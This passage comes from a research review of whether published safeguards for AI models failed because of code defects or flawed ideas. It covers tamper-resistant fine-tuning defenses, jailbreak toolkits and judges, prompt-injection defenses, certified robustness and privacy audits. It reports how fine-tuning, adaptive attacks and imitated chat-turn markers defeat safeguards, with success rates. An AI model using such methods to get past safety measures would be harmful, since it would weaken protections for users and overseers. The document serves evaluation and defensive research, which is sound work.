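| A different learning-rate schedule defeats TAR | Limit of the idea |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data restores harmful answers | Limit of the idea |
| The corrected TAR garbles harmless biology | Limit of the idea |

I don't count RepNoise's missing shuffle as a code defect, because the code followed its settings and the published number was right for that order of the data. The mistake was to draw a conclusion from a single run. This classification is arguable, since a real attacker would probably shuffle. TAR's results also vary with the order of the data, but its developers meant to test that variation and a library prevented this, so I count the sampler problem as a code defect. I count the two data faults as defects for a similar reason, because the programs trained or tested on material that didn't belong there.

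The chat template is a harder case because TAR's developers used WMDP's official format, which was not a coding error. However, the claim that a model has forgotten something is not limited to one prompt format. The contaminated data had left the knowledge in the model, and whether the test detected it depended on the format used.

Part of the case for blaming the idea behind TAR is how it stops an attack. Qi and colleagues found that its gradients are extremely large in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and they suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights break the model. When they adjusted the learning-rate schedule to avoid the jumps, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. The revised TAR paper reports that accuracy on ordinary subjects is also low after the attacks that TAR withstands, which fits this explanation. The threat model permits adjusting the schedule,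 because it lets the attacker fine-tune freely within a compute budget.

RepNoise's developers said their method removes information about harmful answers. But after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the model largely went back to giving such answers, so the information was probably still there. Qi and colleagues make the same argument about TAR, because a TAR-trained model largely recovered its accuracy on biosecurity questions after fine-tuning on the retain data. This evidence is weaker, because the retain data comes from a biology-related collection sorted by a language model and may still contain some relevant material.

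### Faults in shared jailbreak code

Several public toolkits provide code for testing jailbreak defenses, and a bug in one of them can affect every paper that uses it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a new toolkit, lists several such bugs.

One group of bugs involves tokens, the numbered words and word fragments that a model reads. Some attacks search for a sequence of tokens to add to a request, but users of a hosted model can only send text. When the service turns that text back into tokens, neighbouring tokens can merge, so the model receives a different sequence from the one the attack found. Older toolkits checked for merges only inside the added sequence and missed those at its edges. Across 3,000 attack runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, checking the whole conversation ruled out about 2% more sequences and affected 94% of the runs.

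An unreachable sequence can inflate ASR if the test program feeds tokens straight to the model, because it then records a success that no user could repeat. Overall, however, the tokenization bugs lowered ASR on some models, making them look safer than they were. After the toolkit's developers fixed the check for such sequences, along with misaligned spaces and faulty end-of-turn markers, ASR on those models rose by up to 28% with the same weights, data and attack algorithm. That figure covers all the tokenization fixes together, so it doesn't show how much any one of them mattered.

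*AdversariaLLM* also found models packaged with chat templates that differ from their developers' own, and wrong length settings that cut off long texts inconsistently. It gives no ASR for either problem. Cutting off an answer could lower ASR by removing a harmful ending or raise it by removing a late refusal.

System prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, can also distort comparisons. In the paper's example, a model that learned to resist attacks under one system prompt may be less robust under another. Testing it only with the first prompt would make the attack success rate (ASR) too low, though the paper doesn't measure by how much.

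Batching, which saves time by running several prompts at once, is a less obvious source of error. Programs pad the shorter prompts, which shouldn't change the answers by much. But with the standard library function, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same 256-token answer in a batch as it did alone only 19% of the time. AdversariaLLM's own function raised this to 71%. The worst result in the comparison was for R2D2, a version of Zephyr-7B with adversarial training against jailbreaks. Its batched answers matched its unbatched ones for an average of less than one token with the standard function and 110 tokens with AdversariaLLM's. Anyone who tested R2D2 in batches with the standard function may have scored answers that the model wouldn't normally give. *AdversariaLLM* doesn't report whether those answers were more or less harmful.

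### Judges that miss harm and judges that invent it

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. It reports precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. Together they give the bias:

reported ASR = true ASR × recall / precision

A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would flag about 117 responses as harmful for every 100 that were. Three general chat models used as judges had similar or better precision (0.81 to 0.94), but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The worst of them would flag only 6 or 7 responses for every 100 harmful ones, so almost any safeguard tested with it would appear highly effective.

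The paper recommends reporting ASR corrected for precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses a judge missed, so the judge with a recall of 0.06 would still count only 6% of them. Precision also changes from test to test. A good safeguard leaves few harmful responses, so false alarms make up a larger share of what the judge flags.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found far more false alarms. Its team ran five attacks on four open-weight models, used one judge to flag harmful responses, and collected human labels for 6,642 of the flagged responses. People considered only 1,437 (22%) of these harmful. (The paper reverses the percentages for harmful and harmless, but it also notes that more harmful labels are rarer, which supports the counts.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of the same responses.

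The team labelled only responses that the first judge had already flagged. This sample leaves out most of the plain refusals that judges get right, so the result doesn't mean that judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use. The sample also can't be used to measure how much harm the first judge missed.

One of the five attacks, best-of-N, is especially prone to false alarms because it makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison, it went from the highest ASR of the attacks to the lowest when the team multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. This correction can lower the ASR too much. If 22% of flagged responses are actually harmful and the errors are independent, a request with ten flagged responses has a 92% chance of including at least one real success. The paper advises collecting several flagged responses per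 request.

Changing the judge can reverse which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack with a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. In another of the paper's examples, a judge that searches for fixed phrases gave an attack success rate of 0% on every model, while a different judge gave rates of up to 43%.

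Most of these judge errors occur because the judge measures harm badly even when it runs as its developers wrote it, so they aren't code defects. Papers that use different judges also report different measurements under the same name.

### Few known defects in the defenses themselves

Few code defects in jailbreak defenses have been documented. None of this work on toolkits and judges traces a published defense's score to a faulty line of code, the way Carlini did for Sabre. The closest case is R2D2, but the fault there is in the batching function, and nobody has shown that it changed a published result.

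The clearest example is a protection built into tokenizers, the programs that turn text into tokens. Chat models use reserved tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins. If text from a user or a web page can produce those tokens, the model can mistake it for an instruction from the developer. Tokenizers offer a setting to prevent this, but *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) found that the setting misses the markers on more than half of widely deployed chat tokenizers, so an application that relies on it may have no protection.

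The paper proposes a tokenizer that never turns outside text into reserved tokens. This closes the gap, but the imitation marker remains as ordinary text. When the text imitated a system prompt, models complied 68.0% of the time with the new tokenizer, up from 46.9%, averaged over the models tested.

Known defects may be scarce partly because few people have looked for them. The *AdversariaLLM* toolkit doesn't yet directly support defenses that wrap around a model, such as SmoothLLM, so its corrected attacks haven't been used to test their code. *A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't study the effect of particular defenses, but it suggests that judges may do even worse on Circuit Breakers, a defense that trains a model to produce garbled text in response to unsafe requests.

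## Re-evaluations of many defenses at once

Audits of hand-picked cases like Sabre can't give a failure rate. Other research teams have attacked every defense in a group of published ones, and their results come closer to a rate, at least for the kinds of defense they chose. But most of these teams were testing whether the defenses worked, not whether the code was correct, so the share of failures caused by code has to be inferred from what they wrote about each case.

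### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defenses that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, except two that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

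PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, fell from a claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%. A defense that randomly resizes and pads each image fell from 32.8% to 0%. Its developers had considered an attack that averages over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone.

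Most of these failures came from the design of the defense and from attacks that didn't account for it. Only one involved something like a bug. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, divided by numbers very close to zero when calculating gradients, so the gradients exploded. Athalye and colleagues had to fix this before their attack worked. However, the defense's developers had tested it with only a single gradient step, which is too weak against a randomised model, so their result can be explained without the instability.

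The study could easily have missed other bugs. Only four of the nine defenses had complete public code at the time, and the team wrote its own versions of all nine. The study mentions private correspondence with some developers, but not whether they accepted the results.

### One attack for every model

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a program meant to remove the attacker's choices from the evaluation. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, and one uses no gradients. The model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

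"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested over 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack. Among 49 deterministic models, robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, and the exception differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Most of the drops were modest, but 13 exceeded 10 points, and 8 of those exceeded 30. Accuracy was also lower than reported in all nine tests of randomised models, by more than 10 points in seven.

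Croce and Hein used the developers' own models when available and otherwise retrained models from released code. Several developers didn't reply or couldn't supply a model, so the sample leaves out defenses whose software they couldn't obtain. Croce and Hein don't say whether the other developers agreed with the new scores.

AutoAttack is also a poor tool for finding causes, because it replaces the original attack's code and settings together. If a score drops from 60% to 35%, the original attack may have had a bug, or too few steps, or an unsuitable loss function. Croce and Hein mostly blame step sizes, loss functions and a lack of variety among attacks. On one CIFAR-10 model, their improved PGD left 80% accuracy with the usual loss function and 41% with a different one. The usual loss had run into the same saturation problem as with defensive distillation. (The model's developers had reported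 43%, so this hadn't misled them.)

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard, which grew to more than 120 evaluations. Croce and colleagues rerun each evaluation when they have the model, and they found that several published defenses were much less robust than reported. The leaderboard excludes models with zero gradients, randomness or an optimization loop, because no standard attack is reliable against them. This rules out diffusion purification and any defense that rounds its inputs, as the second version of Sabre does. The leaderboard therefore can't show how common code defects are in the designs where audits have found them.

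AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an eligible model. k-Winners Take All is a defense that keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. One version had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Running the gradient-free attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users when its gradient-free attack finds noticeably more errors than its other attacks.

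### Thirteen defenses, one by one

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) is the best source for a count, and describes how the team analysed each of thirteen defenses. The team chose defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, took only one for each idea, and didn't drop any after seeing the results. The developers' code for every defense was public or available on request.

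All thirteen defenses failed, at least partly. Developers of twelve confirmed the results, and the thirteenth team didn't respond. According to Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, all but three of the papers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed with knowledge of the particular defense.

Tramèr and colleagues don't count causes, but their case descriptions make a rough count possible. The table uses the main reason they give for the original result being too good:

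- **Code defect:** the software did something that its authors didn't intend or that contradicts the paper, and this explains the result.
- **Badly set attack:** the attack was suitable but had, for example, too few steps.
- **Attack not adapted:** the attack ignored part of the defense, or its goal didn't match how the defense makes decisions.
- **Idea fails:** the defense's central assumption is false, or the defense works by hiding its gradients.

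In the last column, "possible" means the evidence suggests a code defect but doesn't confirm it. Percentages are robust accuracy unless labeled otherwise.

| Defense | Original attack | New attack | Main cause | Code defect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-Winners Take All | 50% | 0.2% | Idea fails | No |
| The Odds are Odd | 71% of attacks detected | 0% detected | Idea fails | No |
| Generative classifiers | Not quoted | 0% on CIFAR-10 | Attack not adapted | No |
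| Sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Typically fails with 15 changed | Attack not adapted | No |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | 24% | Under 0.5% | Attack not adapted | No |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Code defect | Yes |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Badly set attack | No |
| EMPIR | 13.5%, with larger changes allowed | 1.5% | Attack not adapted | No |
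| Temporal dependency | Some attacks fail at any size | All succeed | Not established | Possible |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 44% | Attack not adapted | Possible |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Attack not adapted | No |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Attack not adapted | No |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Not quoted | 0% on CIFAR-10 | Idea fails | Possible |

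The clear case is error-correcting codes, a defense that combines many small classifiers. Its code applied a sigmoid function, a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack then took another logarithm. These functions partly cancel mathematically, but computing them in sequence was so numerically unstable that the gradient was useless. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and also changed the loss function. Accuracy fell from 57% to below 20%, and further improvements to the attack brought it below 5%. Because the repair changed two things at once, the initial drop is harder to attribute to the code error than it was with the one-line fixes to Sabre. The defense's paper also reported an accuracy of nearly 40% at a limit that allows every image to become plain grey, which is the same kind of warning sign that appeared in Sabre's paper.

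The temporal dependency defense detects altered speech recordings by checking whether the first part of a recording gives the same transcript alone as it does within the whole. The developers tested the defense with an attack that sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. An unlimited attack should always succeed eventually, so Tramèr and colleagues were confident that there was an error. They wrote their own attack from the paper's description, and it worked every time. This suggests a bug in the developers' attack, but the code for that attack was never public.

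Mixup inference blends each input with other images before classifying it. The paper's main text describes an attack that averages several finished adversarial images, while its appendix describes a stronger one that averages gradients during optimization. The code ran the weaker attack, which is a bug only if the authors meant to use the stronger one.

In Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the attack code left out PGD's sign step. Without it, the attack barely changes the input when the model is confident, because the gradients are tiny. The developers said they had intended this, and their paper doesn't define PGD, so the omission doesn't meet the rule for a code defect. The defense itself uses the same version of PGD and counts how many steps it takes to fool the model. Tramèr and colleagues think the standard version would probably have made the defense more effective, so the omission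 may have weakened both the attack and the defense.

Code errors therefore clearly caused 1 of the 13 failures (8%), and possibly 4 (31%). Some of the other labels are debatable. EMPIR, for example, combines networks of different numerical precision, and Tramèr and colleagues say little about why its original tests went wrong. Relabeling it wouldn't change the share for code unless someone found a bug.

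The thirteen defenses weren't a random sample, because the team took one defense per idea and only from major conferences. Even if the sample were random, it is so small that one clear case would be compatible with a true share anywhere from below 1% to about 36%.

### Is a failed attack itself a bug?

One could object that this count is too narrow because it treats a wrong logarithm as an implementation error, but not a wrong step size. An attack is a program for finding inputs that fool a model, so if such inputs exist and it doesn't find them, it has failed, whichever mistake is the cause.

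The ensemble diversity defense illustrates this objection. Its developers trained several networks to disagree in their less likely predictions, then tested them with a ten-step attack in which each step was a tenth of the permitted change. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues took the developers' own evaluation code and tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 to 10%. Changing one or two numbers in the code therefore lowered accuracy as much as many bug fixes do.

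But the program had done exactly what the paper said, so a reviewer who compared the two would have found no discrepancy. A careful reader could have noticed the ten steps from the paper alone. With error-correcting codes, the reason for the strange result was visible only in the program. Both mistakes produce a false score, but this difference affects what reviewers should look at, which is a good reason to keep the narrow definition.

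The share depends heavily on where the line goes:

| What counts as an implementation error | Defenses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear code defects | 1 of 13 | 8% |
| Also possible code defects | 4 of 13 | 31% |
| Also badly set attacks | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Also attacks not adapted to the defense | 11 of 13 | 85% |
| Any attack that missed inputs a better one finds | 13 of 13 | 100% |

The last definition doesn't work for a count, because every re-evaluation that lowers a score would meet it. Most of the increase comes from attacks that weren't adapted to the defense, which can happen without a bug. Carlini points out that someone who has spent six months building a defense has little reason to try hard to break it, since breaking it would make the paper unpublishable. Each major conference also received 50 to 100 defense papers at the time, more than the available experts could review.

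### Jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses

Language-model defenses have repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an e-mail or a web page. The team chose the defenses to cover four approaches: special prompts, extra training, filters, and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker.

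"The Attacker Moves Second" tested twelve defenses using automated attacks that learn from earlier attempts and a competition for human attackers with more than 500 participants. All twelve defenses failed, most with an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most of them. The ASR against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense, was 100% on a standard set of harmful requests.

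The team tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. One, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model trained to resist prompt injections. A fixed attack text supplied with AgentDojo had an ASR of 5% against it, and the automated attack had an ASR of 96%. The other seven work alongside an existing model, and the table lists the ASR of both attacks against them on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini.

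| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed → adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

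The fixed attack never works on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so any defense on that model would seem perfect in this test, even one that does nothing. Under the adaptive attack, Spotlighting lowered the ASR on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which may be real protection. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger attack budget would remove most of it, but they didn't test this. PIGuard also seems to help on both models, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

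All twelve defenses tested failed, but that isn't the failure rate for all such defenses. The test left out designs in which the agent settles on a plan before reading any outside material, because the team's attack would nearly always have failed against them. The team says these designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

Nasr and colleagues blame fixed test sets and generic attacks for the original results. They name no code defects in the defenses or their original evaluations, and don't say whether the developers accepted the findings. They checked all their attacks by hand for flaws in the scoring, a sensible precaution because one automated attack had learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. But they implemented at least Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching themselves, so their tests of those defenses couldn't reveal bugs in the original implementations.

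### Safeguards for open-weight models

Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM as representatives of safeguards against fine-tuning. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities. The team trained their own protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B, then used two attacks that need little compute and no fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests, the stronger attack raised SEAM's ASR from 2% to 73% and TAR's from 5% to 26%. The same attack reached 85% on the model with neither safeguard, so TAR still prevented many harmful answers.

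The attack tried 96 variants on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, which gives a judge many chances to wrongly mark an attempt as successful. The paper also reports conflicting ASRs for TAR on another set of requests, HarmBench, with 33% in one table and 77% in another, apparently for the same attack. Re-evaluations can contain errors too, and this one includes no response from the safeguards' developers.

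Kuo and colleagues say the safeguards failed because they suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. This counts as a failure of the idea under the rule used for the thirteen image and speech defenses. Nasr and colleagues' explanation for their twelve cases mostly fits the category of attacks that weren't adapted to the defense. Neither group attributes any of the 14 failures to code.

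A wide definition would change this count too, and for language models it would also have to cover the choice of judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that attacks written in less common languages had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0% when the judge looked for keywords, but 2.7% when a language model scored the answers using a stricter guide.

The zero is weak evidence that the original code was sound, because neither study audited it. For TAR, for example, Qi and colleagues worked with the developers' models and code, and their study and the developers' own corrections revealed faults in the training data and the test attacks. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models and found a weakness in the method. The same safeguard would therefore count as a code problem in one study and as a failed idea in the other.

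## Proved guarantees that fail in the implementation

When a new attack breaks a safeguard like TAR, people can disagree about whether the code or the idea was at fault. There is much less doubt when a defense comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. If an attack within that limit succeeds and the proof is correct, the fault must lie in the code or in an assumption that the code doesn't meet. Researchers have found such failures in certified robustness, which rules out adversarial examples, and in differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about its training data.

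### What a certificate promises

A certified defense gives each input a radius and guarantees that no change smaller than the radius will alter the model's answer. One widely studied method is randomized smoothing, which Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, called the only certification method so far that scaled to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. The certified radius is

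R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability that it gets the second most common answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%.

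With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The method measures distance as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who stays within the radius could change one pixel by almost 0.64, or 100 pixels by almost 0.064 each.

The program can't calculate the two probabilities exactly, so it estimates them, typically from 100,000 noisy copies, allowing a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The theorem accounts for this sampling error, but it assumes arithmetic with unlimited digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only about 7 or 16 significant digits. With 16 digits, adding 1 to 10¹⁷ gives exactly 10¹⁷.

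### Networks built to exploit rounding

Voráček and Hein demonstrated the problem with a one-line classifier. It takes a single pixel value, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back, and outputs 1 if the result equals the original value. The two values are always equal in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic the output depends on which digits the computer rounds away.

The test succeeded essentially every time when the pixel value came from adding noise to 210/255, but only 46% of the time when it came from adding noise to 0. With σ = 0.5, smoothing therefore certified the answer 1 for every value within 1.26 of 210/255. That range includes 0, which is 0.82 away, but the smoothed classifier's answer there is 0. The theorem relies on noisy copies of two nearby inputs being hard to tell apart, and here the rounding reveals which input a copy came from.

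Voráček and Hein extended this trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two classes. Their classifier received a certified radius of 3 on every image, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

Their repair replaces the floating-point noise with whole-number pixel values, which the program draws from a distribution it can calculate to any precision. The one-line classifier then gets a correct radius of only 0.6. On four ordinary CIFAR-10 models, the repair changed the share of images certified at any given radius by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the comparison gives no sign that the flaw had inflated those models' results.

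Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, attacked MIPVerify, a program for proving that no change to an input within a limit ε will fool a given network. They built a neuron that adds 10¹⁷, subtracts 10¹⁷ and adds 1. The result is 1 if the 1 is added last, but 0 if it is added earlier, because rounding removes it. The network added it last, while the commercial solver inside MIPVerify used its own order.

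The team used this neuron as a hidden switch in an MNIST classifier. When the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05, the network shifted its answer by one digit, so that a 3 became a 4. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.1 could therefore fool it on every test image. MIPVerify reported an error rate under attack of 4.38%, the same as for the network without the switch.

Zombori and colleagues could expose the switch by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This left normal accuracy at 98.11% and disabled the switch about half the time. In a test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem on 98.3% of test images. The repair works against this construction, but the team expects other numerical attacks to be possible.

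### Ordinary networks at the edge of their certificates

These purpose-built networks matter if a regulator has to certify a model from a developer who might cheat, but they are less relevant to an honest defense paper. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used normally trained networks and altered only the images. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could barely prove it safe, then searched for a tiny further change that fooled the running network.

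Tests of 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same kind of network layer produced a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method that rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of these, and the other four implementations accounted for between 8 and 18 each. A guarantee proved for a network can therefore fail on one graphics processor setting even when no counterexample is known on another.

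A more cautious verifier, CROWN, made no false claims about the darkened images because it couldn't certify any of them. Jia and Rinard warn against proving safety at a limit of 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, because the rounding error may be larger than the difference. They suggest restricting a network's weights and activations to a coarse grid, so that rounding can't change the answer.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) started from unaltered test images and, in most experiments, used unaltered networks. They moved each image towards the point where the model changes its answer, then looked for a misclassified image within the certified radius of the original. If the certificates were correct, every figure in the table below would be zero, apart from the small error rate that smoothing permits.

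| Certificate | Model | False certificates found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact formula | Random linear classifiers | About 50% |
| Exact formula | 45 linear MNIST classifiers | 0% to 23.2% |
| β-CROWN | Very small MNIST network | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | Normally trained MNIST network | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) |
| Randomized smoothing | MNIST network | 0.05% to 21.1% |

The 50% rate arises because rounding makes a radius too large about as often as too small. For one of the linear MNIST classifiers, the certified radius and the size of the attack differed only in the thirteenth decimal place. The computer also rounds when it measures the size of the attacker's change. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on that size, the rates fell to about 5% for the random linear classifiers and at most 0.16% for the linear MNIST classifiers. They didn't apply this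 stricter test to the neural networks.

The 15.8% is also not the share of certificates that would be false in a normal evaluation. For the two verifiers, the team first found an adversarial example by moving in steps of 0.00001, then ran each verifier to check whether the network was safe at exactly that distance. A paper that certifies every image at one fixed limit will include few images whose adversarial examples begin so close to that limit.

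Voráček and Hein couldn't reproduce the smoothing result. They point out that the smoothed classifier's answer is a vote among random copies, so a single wrong vote may be due to chance, and that trying many candidate images makes such an error likely. Jin and colleagues' figures fit this objection. At the highest noise level, the rate fell from 21.1% with 100 copies per vote to 4.8% with 10,000. Using more copies reduces sampling error, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce rounding error.

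Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, in which the program keeps a lower and upper bound for every number, rounds outwards, and reports the lower bound of the radius. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to 0%. They left applying the method to neural networks for later work.

### Bugs in the verifiers

Verifiers can be wrong because their code rounds numbers where the proof assumes exact arithmetic, but they also have ordinary bugs. These bugs are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer for a difficult case. If one verifier reports that a network is safe and no other tool finds a counterexample, the report may be correct, or the other tools may have missed a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* recounts that the verifier Marabou appeared to verify 100% of a set of transformer networks at a 2023 competition, but the result later turned out to be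 unsound.

*DelBugV* (2023) explains that when one verifier reports a counterexample and another reports a proof, anyone can run the network on the counterexample to see which verifier is wrong. This check can't help when both verifiers make the same mistake.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made test cases with known answers for verifiers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts could find. Any verifier that certifies one of these cases as robust must be wrong.

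The team tested four verifiers, with these results:

| Verifier | False proofs out of 206 |
| --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN, two search strategies | 10 and 7 |
| NeuralSAT, two search strategies | 10 and 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 |

The two zeros make the tools look slightly better than they should, because neither tool could process the 20 cases with transformer networks, and a verifier that runs out of time also makes no false claim.

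The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a mistake in auto_LiRPA, a library they share. Some networks contain a layer that averages the values in a small window, then moves the window and averages again. The library's code treated the window as always moving by its own width, so it calculated wrong bounds, without a warning, when windows overlapped. The library's developers fixed this after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their program works with an outside solver, but the cause is still unknown.

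All the false proofs involved averaging layers, transformers or the tanh activation function, and none occurred on the plainer networks. Zhou and colleagues consider mature verifiers sound in most cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of the benchmark in which every case has a counterexample. The original benchmark also contains cases without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every proof is wrong.

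### Auditing a privacy guarantee

A trained model can reveal whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during the computation. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A training program M is (ε, δ)-private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

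Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε measures privacy loss, not the limit on pixel changes. A small ε means the person's records hardly affect the output, while δ allows for a small probability that this protection fails.

An audit turns the definition into a test. The auditor trains many models with the record and many without it, then guesses from each model whether the record was there. Let S be the set of models for which the auditor guesses "yes". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct guesses when the record was present. The probability on the right is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of "yes" guesses when it was absent. The definition becomes TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and rearranging it gives

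ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose a program's stated guarantee is ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and the auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it. If the auditor guesses "yes" for 200 of the first group and 10 of the second, the TPR is 20% and the FPR is 1%. The formula gives ε ≥ ln(19.999) ≈ 3.0. If the guarantee held, the TPR could be at most about 2.7% at this FPR.

The measured rates could be partly due to chance, so a careful auditor uses the least favourable values that fit the counts. At 95% confidence, these are a true positive rate of about 17.6% and a false positive rate of about 1.8%, which still give a lower bound on ε of about 2.3. The program therefore breaks its guarantee. If the proof is right, either the code has a bug or the program doesn't meet one of the proof's assumptions. In a real case, described in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr and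 colleagues audited an open-source training program and refuted its privacy claim.

A low audit result doesn't prove that a program is private. Kifer and colleagues explain that the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible output, while an audit tests only a few. A weak guessing method also gives a low bound, just as a weak attack gives a high robust accuracy.

### Randomness that differs from the proof

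Proofs for private training often assume that the program samples each batch, giving every record the same independent chance of entering it. Training code commonly shuffles the data and divides it into batches instead. With ten batches per pass through the data, shuffling puts each record in exactly one of them. Sampling with a 10% chance per batch leaves a record out of all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

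An attacker who sees the result of every batch therefore has nothing to detect about 35% of the time under sampling, but always has something under shuffling. Sampling also puts a record in two or more batches about 26% of the time, which exposes it more. Neither method is safer in every respect, so an ε calculated for sampling isn't valid for code that shuffles, even if every line runs as its programmer intended. The developers have to switch the code to sampling or use a proof that covers shuffling.

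The noise can also be more predictable than the proof assumes. Holohan (2023), in *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy*, warns that an attacker can find a 32-bit seed by trying all 4.3 billion possibilities. Anyone who knows the seed and the program can regenerate the noise and subtract it. People also tend to choose seeds such as 0, 1 and 42. Fixed seeds help researchers repeat an experiment, but Holohan recommends a cryptographically secure generator for releasing sensitive results.

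### What carries over to defenses without a theorem

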